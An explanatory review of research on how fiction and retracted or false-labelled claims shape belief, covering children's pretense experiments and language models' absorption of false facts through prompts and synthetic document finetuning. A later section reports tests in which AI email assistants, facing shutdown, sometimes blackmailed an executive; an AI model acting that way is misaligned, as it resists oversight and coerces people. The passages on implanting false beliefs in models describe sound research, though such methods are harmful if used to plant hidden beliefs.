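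Repetition made the unlabelled statements seem truer, as usual, but made the statements labelled false seem less true. This agrees with the average that Ye and colleagues calculated for statements marked as false. Koger also expected repetition to affect people more if they had poorer memory for the source, but did not find this, which is modest evidence against the lost-source explanation.

The wording of a label matters too. Ye and colleagues describe research in which marking false information as "disputed" by fact-checkers did little to reduce the influence of repetition, while the label "false" eliminated it. This makes sense because people can dispute a true claim. How well people remember a label also depends on the type of statement. In *Effects of Statement Type and Study Context on Memory*, participants remembered "true" and "false" equally well for comparisons, but in some conditions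 they remembered "true" better for definitions.

Koger's result is compatible with the warehouse experiment, in which students kept using the paint in their explanations despite a correction on the very next page, because the tasks were different. Koger's participants judged the statement itself, which could remind them of its label. The warehouse students had to explain some fumes, and the question didn't mention the closet. Someone could correctly judge "the closet contained paint" to be false and still name paint as the cause of the fumes. A label that helps people on a true-or-false test may therefore protect them less when they reason about something else.

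### A factual story that turns out to be invented

In *Persistence of belief change in the face of deception*, Green and Donahue (2011) connected this research to stories. They assigned 160 people to five groups. Four groups read a story involving drug addiction, and the fifth read no story. One of these four knew from the start that the story was fiction, and the other three thought it was factual. Afterwards, the researchers told one of those three that the story contained accidental errors and another that its author had deliberately deceived readers.

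The story changed attitudes in all four groups of readers. Those who learned of the deception thought worse of the author, but their attitudes still differed from those of people who had read nothing. When the researchers asked readers to circle parts of the story that seemed false, the responses suggested that readers wanted to correct for the inaccuracies but did not know how.

That difficulty is understandable, because news of an author's deception, like a general warning, doesn't identify the false parts. The attitudes may also have been reasonable. One was that drug addiction among children is an important problem, which a person can still believe after learning that a particular story was invented. With only about 30 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a partial correction. The experiment is good evidence that discrediting a story does not automatically undo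 its influence, but weaker evidence that readers kept beliefs they should have dropped.

### Why a retraction is a different test from a novel

When someone retracts a factual report, readers have to revise a belief that was reasonable to form. The report can keep influencing them even if they quarantine fiction perfectly, because it entered as an ordinary belief and quarantine never applied to it. Nobody asserts a novel's claims as fact, so if a reader comes to believe its false claim about an ocean, quarantine has failed.

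The two cases also give readers different information. A retraction implies that the closet did not contain paint, but the word "novel" doesn't tell readers whether the Atlantic is the largest ocean. However, readers may suspect that a retraction is a cover-up, and they have no such reason to doubt that a novelist made things up. Withdrawing the claim about the paint also leaves the fire unexplained, whereas anyone who knows about the Pacific can reject the claim about the Atlantic without leaving anything unexplained. The best-supported explanation of continued influence therefore applies poorly to the incidental facts in fiction.

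Researchers could compare retracted claims with fiction by putting the same false claim in a news report, a news report they later retract, and a story labelled as fiction, with a neutral version of each. If the retracted report misled people more than the story did, having once accepted a claim would make it harder to discard. If both misled people equally, merely reading the claim would be enough to mislead them. Green and Donahue's results somewhat favour the second possibility, since their story changed attitudes whether readers knew from the start that it was fiction or learned afterwards that it was false. But they measured broad attitudes, so the question remains open for specific facts such as the size of an ocean.

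## How young children separate pretense from reality, and when they fail

Adults have had decades to learn what a novel is, so experiments on them can't show whether quarantine is present from early childhood or develops through learning. If people have to learn it, young children should confuse what they pretend with what is real. Research has mostly found that they don't do this in pretend play, contrary to Jean Piaget, who wrote in 1929 of their "perpetual confusions" between the two. Children do less well with imaginary monsters and with facts in storybooks.

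### What children get right

Children start to pretend at about 15 months. According to Liao and Gendler, even children that young show few signs of believing that a real object has the features they give it in the game. By age three, they can explain that a child can see and pet a real dog but not a pretend one.

*Children's understanding of distinctions between 'real' and 'not-real'* (Bunce, 2007) reviews many of the experiments. In one, two-year-olds watched a teddy pour pretend tea over a pig, and when someone handed them a towel, they dried the pig. In another, children watched films of one person eating grapes and another pretending to, with any food hidden from view. From about two and a half, they could tell which person had real grapes.

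In 1986, Henry Wellman and David Estes asked children aged three to five about pairs such as a boy who has a cookie and a boy who is thinking about one. Most children knew which cookie someone could see or eat. They sorted real and imagined things correctly 88 percent of the time.

Three-year-olds did worse in a 1993 study by Jacqueline Woolley and Wellman, which tested whether children think imagining an object can make it appear. The children imagined that an empty box contained an object such as a pencil, and about half of the three-year-olds then said they would find a real one inside. Fear or desire can't explain this answer, because few children feel either about a pencil. But some of the three-year-olds may have thought the question was about the game, in which the box does contain a pencil.

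### A monster in an empty box

Paul Harris and colleagues published the best-known test of these limits in 1991. They first asked four- and six-year-olds whether ordinary objects (such as a cup), imagined objects, and imagined supernatural beings (such as a flying witch) were real, and whether other people could see them. Between 86 and 90 percent of the children's answers were correct.

The children then imagined a puppy in one empty box and a monster in another. They chose which box to put a finger into, and said whether they would rather use a stick. Most insisted that the monster was only pretend, but they tended to avoid its box, and those who did approach it preferred the stick.

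In a further experiment, the researcher left the room and a camera recorded what the children did with the boxes. When the researcher came back, the children sounded less certain than before, and some said they had wondered whether the creature might be inside. Because what the children said had also changed, their actions did not simply contradict their words.

Carl Johnson and Harris ran a version without a monster in 1994. Four- and six-year-olds checked that two boxes were empty, then imagined a fairy or an ice-cream cone in one of them. When asked, 84 percent correctly said they were just pretending. The researcher then left for two minutes, and some of the children looked inside the boxes.

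Johnson and Harris used the children's later explanations to divide them into "credulous" and "sceptical" groups. The credulous children were more likely to have opened the box with the imagined contents, and suggested that magic might have put something there. The sceptical children mostly left the boxes alone and insisted that they were empty. Boredom alone would not explain a preference for the box with the imagined contents, since the other box would have been equally distracting.

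### Why children look inside

Harris and colleagues suggested that imagining something makes it seem more likely, much as a person who easily remembers a plane crash may overestimate the chance of another. If so, imagination does affect what children believe, but only slightly. A child who has just pictured an ice-cream cone in the box would find it a little harder to rule out that one is there.

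Claire Golomb and Regina Galasso proposed in 1995 that the children were still playing. When they repeated the experiment, most children again said that the monster was pretend, and those who opened the boxes made comments that sounded as if they were still playing. However, the researcher stayed in the room, which may have kept some children from opening the boxes or admitting to odd ideas. Golomb and Galasso also clearly ended the game and brought out toys at the same time, so they could not tell which affected the children.

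Bourchier and Davis (2000), in *Individual and developmental differences in children's understanding of the fantasy-reality distinction*, tested whether having a possibility in mind was enough to affect children's behaviour. As Bunce describes the experiment, children either imagined animals inside boxes or put pictures of animals inside them, and behaved much the same way in both cases. A picture brings an animal to mind without any pretending, so the result favours the explanation that imagining something makes it seem more likely over the explanation that the children were continuing a game.

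Other results from the same experiment don't fit that explanation well. Most children opened boxes even before anyone had suggested what might be in them. When the researcher left the room, more six- and seven-year-olds than four- and five-year-olds opened the boxes, and the older children were unlikely to be more gullible. Bourchier and Davis suggested that they suspected a trick. A clever child has good reason to check an empty box after an adult draws attention to it and then leaves the room.

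Checking a box requires very little belief that something is inside. Opening it takes a second, so a child who sees one chance in a hundred of finding an ice-cream cone might as well look. Researchers could test this by making children give up a sticker to open the box. If the children were checking just in case, most should stop looking.

Fear explains why children avoid the monster better than it explains why they look for ice cream. Tomita, Kosaka and colleagues (2003) repeated the monster experiment with Japanese children in *The Influences of the Situational Actuality, Recognition of Real Existence, and Evocation*. What the children said about the box was related to whether they thought monsters existed, while what they did when left alone was related to the feelings that imagining the monster had stirred up. Similarly, adults avoid a sugar bottle with a poison label even though they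 know what is in it.

But feelings and beliefs may not be entirely separate. Live Science's *Fearful Kids Can't Separate Fantasy from Reality* describes a study that compared 80 children aged four to six who had severe night-time fears with 32 who did not. The fearful children had more trouble telling fantasy from reality. Their confusion may have made them afraid, or their fear may have made them less willing to say that monsters aren't real.

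Children are less likely to confuse imagined things with real ones when a mistake would matter to someone. In a 1994 experiment by Woolley and Katrina Phelps, one box contained a real sock and another contained only an imagined one. When a person came in who needed a sock, almost all the children handed over the box with the real sock, and most correctly said that it was real when asked. Three-year-olds were more likely than older children to say that the imagined sock was really there, but even they seldom gave that box to the person.

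The children's remarks about wondering whether the creature was inside are the best evidence that imagining affected what they believed. Woolley objected that a child who has just opened a supposedly empty box may feel obliged to give a reason and take one from the game. So the box experiments show at most a faint suspicion in some children. Many of the children may have been frightened or curious without believing anything false.

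### Deciding which characters are real

A child can know that a monster imagined a minute ago is pretend and still wonder whether monsters exist. Children take much longer to learn what exists than to recognize pretense. In a 2008 study by Liat Sayfan and Kristin Lagattuta, nearly two thirds of three-year-olds said that creatures such as monsters and witches were real, compared with 6 percent of five-year-olds.

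Some tests make children seem more confused than they are. In *Do monsters dream?*, Sharon and Woolley (2004) had children sort characters into trays for "real", "pretend" and "not sure". According to Bunce, the children put only a third of the characters in the correct tray, about what random sorting would produce, and used "not sure" 21 percent of the time. But when asked what the characters could do, four- and five-year-olds gave more human traits, such as sleeping and eating dinner with a family, to those they considered real.

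Bunce argues that the word "real" causes some of the trouble. A child who says that Father Christmas is real may mean that he exists, or that the man in the shop is the genuine Father Christmas and not somebody dressed up. In Bunce's experiments, children chose characters to fill roles in a scene, such as a fire, without anyone using the word "real". They showed a better understanding of which characters were fictional than when they sorted similar characters into real and not real.

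Adults tell children that Father Christmas exists, so believing in him is also a poor example of failing to keep pretense separate from reality. Corriveau, Chen and Harris (2015) describe an experiment in which an adult told children aged three to nine that an invisible Princess Alice would help them in a guessing game. When a light suddenly went out, the older children were especially likely to take it as a sign from her that they had guessed wrong. They were trusting an adult and reasoning from what they had been told, which is a different mistake from forgetting that something was a game.

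By about six, children pay attention to how people talk about things they can't see. In a 2006 study by Harris and colleagues, six-year-olds were less sure that God exists than that germs do, and they confidently denied that ghosts and mermaids exist. The researchers point out that adults usually talk about germs as though nobody doubts them, whereas saying "I believe in God" implies that some people don't. In *Children's Imagination* (2022), Harris adds that children seldom come up with fantastical possibilities on their own, but are receptive when adults present them.

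Young children can also misjudge whether a fictional being can act in the real world. In a 2002 experiment by Kang Lee and colleagues, someone claimed that a ghost had jumped out of a book and broken a glass. All the three-year-olds and 55 percent of the four-year-olds accepted the claim. It came from a character in a story or a staged event, so some children may have been judging what happened in the story. Still, the lower rate among four-year-olds suggests that children were learning to separate fiction from reality at this age.

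### Facts from storybooks

Children's books mix facts that children should learn, such as caterpillars turning into butterflies, with events they shouldn't believe, such as frogs turning into princes. In a 2017 review, Emily Hopkins and Deena Weisberg found that children learn selectively from fiction, and that what they learn depends partly on features of the book or programme.

One such feature is whether the character is real. *Learning to Learn From Stories* (Walker, Gopnik and Ganea, 2014) describes a 2009 study by Rebekah Richert and colleagues in which children aged three and a half to five heard how a real or a fantasy character solved a problem. The children were more likely to use the solution on a new problem if it had come from the real character.

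Walker and colleagues then varied the whole story. They read 108 children aged three to five a picture book about a boy's camping trip. In the realistic version, the boy climbs a tree and swims in a pond. In the fantastical version, he talks with a tree and swims in a pond of chocolate. In both, he smells a "Popple Flower" and gets hiccups. The researcher showed the children a photograph of a similar flower, said she had smelled some that day, and asked whether she had got hiccups.

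| Age | Said yes after the realistic story | Said yes after the fantastical story | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 39% | 37 points |
| 4 | 74% | 28% | 46 points |
| 5 | 67% | 6% | 61 points |

Nearly all the children remembered the story, so the difference came from their willingness to apply it to the real world. Even three-year-olds distinguished between the stories, though much less sharply than five-year-olds. Each cell of the table had only about 18 children, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between three- and five-year-olds after the fantastical story was statistically significant.

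These figures don't measure leakage rates, because every group heard a story about the flower before answering the question about the researcher's hiccups. In a small preliminary test, 12 of 14 other children (86 percent) thought a flower could really cause hiccups when they saw the picture on its own. After the realistic story, 67 percent put the same picture in the "real" pile, compared with 27 percent after the fantastical story. The children may therefore have learned nothing from the realistic story, while the fantastical one may have made them doubt something they would otherwise have thought possible.

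Such doubt was useful here because the flower was invented, but it can also make children reject facts. *The Role of Book Features in Young Children's Transfer of Information* describes young children as "naïve skeptics", who more often err by rejecting facts in stories than by believing fantasies. Preschoolers are also less likely to learn facts about animals from books in which the animals behave like people. A child who reads about a guinea pig in trousers may also reject the book's facts about what guinea pigs eat.

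Experience with fantasy seems to sharpen these judgments. In a 2011 study by Richert and Erin Smith, children with more experience of fantasy were less likely to apply solutions from fantastical stories to real problems. Sharon and Woolley found that children who were more inclined towards fantasy were more accurate about what was real. These findings count against the worry that fairy tales confuse children, although children who already understand the difference between fantasy and reality may enjoy fantasy more.

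Researchers still don't agree on when fantasy gets in the way of learning. Weisberg and Richert (2022) wrote in *How, when, and what do young children learn from fictional stories?*, their introduction to a set of studies, that the field did not yet understand the full effect of the different variables. The University of Texas lists a 2025 study by Woolley and two colleagues titled *Children learn cause-and-effect relations from fantastical and realistic storybooks*. If children learn such relations from both, a fantastical setting does not always stop them from learning.

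### Why older children can absorb more errors

The flower experiment appears to contradict Fazio and Marsh's finding that older children repeat more false facts from stories than younger ones, but the results are compatible if a child must both remember an error and accept it in order to repeat it. In an invented example, if younger children remember 30 percent of a story's false facts and accept 80 percent of those, they will repeat 24 percent. If older children remember 80 percent and accept half of those, they will repeat 40 percent, although they are more selective.

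Almost every child in the flower experiment remembered the story, so the children could differ only in whether they accepted what it said. In the study by Fazio and Marsh, by contrast, older children remembered more of the errors. *The malleability of developmental trends* describes a similar pattern in eyewitness memory. People watched a video and then encountered false details that fitted its theme, and older children and adults accepted more of these details than younger children did. Other studies have mostly found younger children more suggestible, so the result depends on how easily the false details fit with what people already understand.

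### Whether adults differ in kind

*Thinking about Fantasy* (Woolley, 1997) reviewed research on children and adults and concluded that they do not think about fantasy in fundamentally different ways. Martarelli and Mast (2013) note that this agrees with Gilbert's account of belief, which also treats the difference between the two groups as small.

Experiments on repetition support this view. Vanderbilt University's *Study shows that repeated statements are more often judged to be true* (2020) reports that repetition made statements seem truer to five-year-olds, ten-year-olds and adults about equally, and that knowing the facts did not protect any of the groups. Fazio suggested that children learn early that statements they hear repeatedly are more often true. If so, learning helps cause this kind of leakage, even though it helps prevent other kinds.

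The evidence favours a difference of degree, rather than kind, between how young children and adults separate pretense from reality. The best case for a difference in kind is three-year-olds, who may expect an imagined pencil to turn up in a box, as no ordinary adult would. But even they usually know when they are pretending, and they make fewer mistakes when someone needs a real object. Children can keep a game separate from reality very early, but they need years to learn which beings exist and which stories are a reliable guide to the world.

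As children get older, they also get better at using this knowledge to manage fear. In a study described by The Psychologist, children suggested how characters in a story could stop being afraid. Older children more often suggested that the characters remind themselves that ghosts aren't real. This kind of reminder doesn't always work, even for adults, such as the visitors on the glass walkway.

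## What language models absorb from text marked as fictional or false

Unlike a child, a language model has to learn from text alone which stories to trust. Framed content is text presented as fiction, supposition, role-play or falsehood. It can reach a model in two ways. A user can put it in the prompt, the text a model reads before it answers. This affects only that conversation, because the model itself doesn't change. A developer can also train the model on it, which adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. These changes carry over to every later conversation, where the prompt includes neither the original text nor its label.

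Researchers usually say that a model believes a claim if it behaves as though the claim were true. "Believes" has only that meaning here, since a model may have nothing that corresponds to a human belief.

### A false fact in the prompt

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, set out to build a model that would treat any fact in its prompt as its own knowledge, and measured how far an ordinary model already did this. They put false statements, such as that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995, in a section of the prompt labelled as facts. They questioned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and counted a response as belief only if it acted on the false fact without naming the prompt as its source.

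On simple questions, the unmodified model did this 9 percent of the time. It went along with false facts more often than that, but usually said where they came from. In a separate test with 80 false facts, it acted on the false fact in 30 percent of responses, but did so without citing the prompt in only 8 percent. A response that begins "according to the facts provided" attributes the claim to its source, as a reader does when saying that St Petersburg is the capital *in the story*. When a user told the model twice that reliable sources disagreed, it maintained the false fact in only 0.6 percent of conversations.

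The researchers also examined the model's internal activity with a Jacobian lens, which translates activity partway through the model into the words that activity points towards. They counted how many of the top ten words were terms such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken". Just after the model read a fact, this count averaged 0.534 for false facts and 0.007 for true ones. The model evidently registered the false facts as false, including some that it then went along with.

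Further training can remove this protection. Sutradhar and Roger trained the model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document's fact given in the prompt. After training on 10,000 facts, the model used new false facts as its own knowledge when answering 86 percent of simple questions. In their main trained model, the internal signal almost vanished, measuring 0.013 for false facts and 0.010 for true ones.

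The prompt presented these claims as facts rather than fiction, and many of them contradicted things the model knew well. The experiment thus shows that even a claim the prompt states as fact is seldom mistaken for the model's own knowledge. A novel would give the model less reason to adopt a claim, but the model might also scrutinize a passing remark in a novel less closely.

### False equations and withdrawn evidence

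Earlier models often followed a user's mistakes. In *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave eight models, most of them released in 2024, maths problems along with false equations of the kind a confused student might write. They tested each model only on problems it had previously solved without the equations. Accuracy fell from 98 to 86 percent for GPT-4o-mini, the most resistant model, and from 77 to 26 percent for Mixtral 8×7B, the least resistant. Telling the models to correct any errors raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy to 88 percent but lowered Mixtral's to 21 percent.

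The models did about as badly when the researchers told them to follow the equations, which suggests that they treated the user's input as an instruction by default. Today's models are much better at mathematics, so these figures are mainly of historical interest. The equations carried no label, so the experiment tested whether models detect an error without testing whether they follow a warning.

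Withdrawing a claim is closer to labelling it. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, asked ten open models to choose the candidate with priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody had priority. In one example, candidate B has both priority and the highest score. The user then withdraws the statement about priority. B is still the right choice, but now because of B's score.

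All the models chose correctly at first. After evidence was withdrawn, they were right 93.1 percent of the time when the answer should have changed but only 46.7 percent when it should have stayed the same. They often dropped a conclusion that was still correct along with the evidence, which is roughly the reverse of the continued-influence effect. Letting the models write a brief reason raised the 46.7 percent figure to 74.5 percent.

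Results on other tasks were less consistent. On two sets of logic problems, the models again did worse when the answer should have stayed the same than when it should have changed (31 against 81 percent correct on one set, 29 against 42 percent on the other). On a task about tracking changing situations, they did slightly worse when the answer should have changed (56 against 65 percent). These models can therefore change their answers too often or too rarely after a withdrawal, depending on the problem.

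### Famous fictions

Models now recognise famous fictions almost perfectly. Sutradhar and Roger paired 24 of them with real things of the same type, such as Hogwarts with Eton College and Gotham with Baltimore, and asked Qwen3-8B whether each was real or fictional. The model gave "real" an average probability of 0.2 percent for the fictions and 99.4 percent for their real counterparts. For names the researchers had made up, such as a mineral called orrenite, the average was 0.8 percent.

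A language model can easily recognize Hogwarts as fictional, because a great deal of writing discusses it as fiction. A novel's false remark about the largest ocean is harder to recognize as false, since the ocean is real and few people will have written about the mistake.

Familiar fiction also seems to disturb a model's other judgments less than unfamiliar inventions. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) gave 21 open models prompts that began with 100 fictional or invented statements. Some came from well-known fiction, such as the claim that SpongeBob SquarePants's home, Bikini Bottom, is in the Pacific Ocean. Others used made-up names, as in "the city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". The models then judged true statements, including one that Surat is in India.

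After the made-up names, the models often stopped accepting more than half of the true statements, generally a larger share than after the well-known fiction. This could be a serious failure to keep invention apart from fact. A milder explanation is that the models were allowed to answer "neither true nor false", and a hundred lines of nonsense may have made that answer seem to fit whatever came next.

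### How synthetic document finetuning works

Training can affect a model much more deeply than a prompt can. In synthetic document finetuning, researchers train an existing model further on generated documents that treat a chosen claim as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works with 24 false claims, usually training a separate copy of the model on each.

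The researchers began with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim was true. Another language model proposed kinds of documents, such as news articles and textbooks, then wrote and revised the documents. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages, which they added partly to stop Llama from mentioning the claim in unrelated conversations.

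During this training, the model only has to predict the next token. The procedure doesn't check whether a sentence is true, so a false sentence changes the parameters in the same way as a true one. The model also absorbed the claims equally well whether the documents cited well-known institutions, made-up ones or none.

*FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) found that models can also learn about invented events from documents that make up only 5 percent of the training text. Training on varied documents, such as news stories and blog posts, improved models' answers to questions about the events more than training on structured lists of the facts did. Some results suggested that the models had learned the general character of the material as well as individual facts. The documents imitated ordinary web pages, so the results are evidence that models learn from invented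 content, but not that they ignore a fiction label.

### Measuring belief depth

A model may repeat a claim without using it for anything else. Slocum and colleagues therefore measured belief depth, which is how much an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in its original training. They looked at whether the model uses the claim in other tasks, defends it under pressure, and represents it as true in its internal activity.

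One of their false claims was that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They tested whether the model would use this claim by asking it for a smart oven's code and for an estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs, which depend partly on how hot the ovens run. They challenged the model by telling it that it had just been trained on something false, or by having another model argue against the claim for four turns. They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity.

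| Kind of false claim | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's original training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Withstood pressure; probes could not tell it from a true claim |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Withstood pressure; probes missed three of five such claims |
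| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly withstood pressure, but probes could detect it |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way under scrutiny; probes could detect it |

The probe results in the table come from a stricter test on a smaller model. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims and searched the model's internals for any difference between them. Such a difference does not prove that the model disbelieves the false claims, because the generated documents used words like "surprising" unusually often and the probes may have detected traces of that style.

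Models trained on the egregious claims behaved inconsistently. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A persuasive prompt could make a model that had not been trained on a false claim use it in many tasks, but the model often abandoned the claim when challenged. Belief from a prompt is therefore much shallower than belief from training, at least for plausible claims.

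In model families ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models believed the implanted claims at least as strongly as smaller ones. Asking a model to reason for longer did not consistently weaken that belief.

This kind of training can also make a model worse at judging what exists, beyond the false fact it was trained on. Sutradhar and Roger trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B on one false fact each. The copies still recognised famous fictions, giving "real" an average probability of 6.3 percent. But for made-up names such as orrenite, the probability of "real" rose from 0.8 to 34.3 percent. Training on thousands of documents that confidently described something untrue apparently made the models more likely to treat an unfamiliar name as real.

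### Training on documents marked as false

Slocum and colleagues also tested the effect of labeling the training documents as false. They put a notice at the top of every document saying that someone had inserted the document into the training data to make models believe something false. A longer version also identified which parts were untrue. Another notice called the text "a fake document from Makebelievistan".

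These notices reduced belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones, which a model is least able to reject by itself. Yet when asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models identified the disclaimer and said the documents were false. They either did not use this ability during training or used it without any effect on what they learned.

By contrast, training framed as role-play did not make the models believe even the plausible claims. The researchers replaced the documents with example conversations between a user and an assistant. Each began with an instruction that listed the claims, identified them as false and told the model to pretend they were true. After training, the researchers removed the instruction and asked the models ordinary questions.

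Neither the conversation format nor the instruction to pretend produced this result alone. Conversations that carried only a notice of falsity still implanted the plausible claims. When the researchers placed the instruction to pretend at the top of documents, it prevented belief in the egregious claims but did not fully prevent belief in the others.

Slocum and colleagues suggest that role-play training changes a part of the model that handles pretending, without changing its ordinary answers. A simpler explanation may be that the instruction already made the false answers easy to predict, so the model had little left to learn. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the longer notice also summarised the false claims, which should have made the documents easier to predict, and models still learned from them.

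The main limit of these tests for questions about fiction is that they used the labels "false" and "fake" rather than "novel". A fiction label gives a weaker reason to reject a claim, so if models absorb plausible claims from documents labeled false, it seems unlikely to protect them better. But novels also differ from these documents in style, and they seldom repeat one false fact in 40,000 different ways. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, belief usually began to appear only after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, so a single false remark in one novel would probably have little effect.

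### Whether a false answer leads to a false decision

A direct question can make the effect of training look larger than it is. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false statements, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", that were not labeled as false. They used 1,000 statements for each false capital. Comparison models were trained on the same text with the true capitals, as a control like the neutral version in a story experiment.

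When the researchers compared the two capitals directly, the trained models favoured the false one 96 to 100 percent of the time. The researchers then set up a game in which a fixed rule picked one of eight city cards using the models' answers to seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was among four listed cities. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with the comparison models' answers.

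This seems to conflict with Slocum and colleagues' finding that models use implanted claims in other tasks. The difference probably comes from the training text. Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents led models to apply a claim more widely, whereas the statements about capitals were short and repetitive and contradicted some of the best-known facts in geography.

Tian and Rizoiu found a different pattern with real misinformation. In January 2020, Facebook posts said that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists during Australia's bushfires. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers trained copies of one model on the false posts, corrected versions or neutral text, then asked them for summaries and briefings about the fires.

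Models trained on the false posts described arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Most of these answers were to prompts that didn't mention arson. Models often repeated the story of the arrests without the number 183, so testing only for the number would have missed much of what they had absorbed. The exact rate after the false posts is uncertain, because it varied from 2 to 8 answers in 12 across three training runs.

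### Fictional stories that change behaviour

Stories can also change what a model does without giving it a false belief. In tests by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, an AI system working as an email assistant encountered information that an executive was about to shut it down and evidence that the executive was having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes responded to dilemmas of this kind with blackmail.

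Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, suggest that science fiction may be partly responsible. They hypothesize that Claude's safety training had covered mostly ordinary conversations, so in this unfamiliar situation the model relied on what it had learned earlier. They think it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories often go, with an AI that turns on people. In a related test, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This fits the idea that the model was playing a character, but does not show that the character came from science fiction.

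To test whether different stories would help, the researchers generated clearly fictional ones in which an AI behaves well. The stories were not about blackmail or similar dilemmas. Training on 14 million tokens of them significantly reduced misconduct in the tests, compared with a model not trained on them. In a larger experiment, the researchers combined stories with documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent.

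The stories affected the model's behaviour even though they were obviously fictional. The model did not need to believe that the characters existed, since a story can change expectations about how an AI acts without supporting any factual claim. The constitution documents also contributed to the drop to 19 percent, but adding about 12,000 stories to such documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

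Kutasov and colleagues are unsure which features of the stories matter. Many of the 12,000 stories described an AI handling difficult conversations calmly, and the researchers think this helped, but any stories about a kind AI might work just as well. The new stories' success is also only indirect evidence about the effect of the old ones. A better test of the science fiction hypothesis would be to train two models from scratch, one with stories about hostile AIs and one without, and compare how often they commit blackmail.

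Sutradhar and Roger's results give some reason to doubt that models misbehave because they think the scenario is fictional. They ran the blackmail scenario on a version of Qwen3.6-27B that they had trained to accept facts in its prompt. The model committed blackmail in 13 of 120 trials with no added statement, and in 8, 13 or 20 of 120 when they told it that the scenario was a real deployment, depending on where in the prompt they put the statement. If the model blackmailed people only because it thought they were fictional, the statement should have reduced the rate wherever it appeared. But the model was not Claude, and it may not have believed the statement.

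## Comparing leakage in people and in language models

The models trained by Slocum and colleagues absorbed plausible false claims from documents labelled as false. This is unusual by human standards only if people would absorb less from similar material under similar conditions. None of the experiments described so far tested people and models on the same material, so any comparison has to combine figures from different studies.

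A model's leakage would be unusual if, under matched conditions, its leakage rate were clearly higher than people's, or if a label removed clearly less of the leakage than it does in people. It would also be unusual if a label that reduced leakage in people increased it in the model.

### What has to match

| Condition | Typical human experiment | Typical model experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Number of exposures | One reading, sometimes a few | One prompt, or 100 to 40,000 training documents |
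| Plausibility | Mostly errors that a reader could believe | Anything from a plausible news event to a new law of gravity |
| Prior knowledge | Estimated from a quiz or from other people | Easy to test directly |
| Label | A general warning or a description of the author | A notice on every document, or no label |
| Delay | Minutes to two weeks | None, or further training |
| Question format | A quiz | Questions, practical tasks or games |
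| Neutral baseline | A neutral version or an unrelated story | Neutral text, the untrained model or nothing |

Researchers can't rely on their own judgment to match claims for plausibility. Slocum and colleagues found that a model's likelihood of giving the false answer before training predicted fairly well how strongly it would believe the claim afterwards. This likelihood was a better predictor than the model's own rating of the claim's plausibility. Its nearest equivalent for people is the share who give the false answer without having read the story.

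Prior knowledge is easier to measure in models than in people. Quizzing people before they read a story may change what they learn from it, but quizzing a model leaves its parameters unchanged.

The label needs the same wording for people and models. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that recent models often overlook the word "not". In 37 to 71 percent of cases, the models gave the same answer to a negated question as to the original, such as "Madrid" for "What is not the capital of Spain?" Telling a model that a claim is "not true" may therefore protect it less than calling the claim "false", much as the label "not poison" did not reassure everyone offered the Kool-Aid. The label "fiction" differs from both because a novel can contain true facts.

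Delay has no exact equivalent in a model, whose parameters stay the same between conversations. The closest substitute is further training on other text. Tian and Rizoiu took models that had learned false capitals and trained them further on text that did not mention the countries concerned. Answers naming the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. People usually remember less of a story as time passes, so further training may not be equivalent to delay in people.

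Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire experiment shows why the neutral baseline matters. They asked models how many people police had charged with deliberately lighting fires, and checked whether the answers were above 50 or 100. The true number was 24. As training continued, wrong results rose from 78 to 86 out of 96 in models trained on the false posts, and from 55 to 68 in models trained on neutral text. The leakage rate, which is the difference between the two groups, therefore fell from 24 to 19 percentage points, although the first group's results alone would suggest that leakage had grown.

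### One reading against thousands of documents

The largest mismatch is in the number of exposures. Slocum and colleagues usually trained a model on 40,000 documents about one claim, totaling 20 million tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 1,000 hours to finish them.

Suppose, with invented figures, that one reading persuades 15 percent of people of a claim, while each training document has a 0.05 percent chance of making a model adopt it. Suppose also that a label halves the chance per document. If *q* is the chance per document and the documents act independently, the chance that the model has adopted the claim after *n* documents is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

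| Documents | Leakage without the label | Leakage with the label | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.025% | 50% |
| 325 | 15% | 7.8% | 48% |
| 10,000 | 99.3% | 91.8% | 8% |

After 10,000 documents, the model seems more than six times as leaky as people. After 325, it seems equally leaky, although one document affects it 300 times less than one reading affects a person. Comparing people and models after different numbers of exposures can therefore create an apparent difference or hide a real one.

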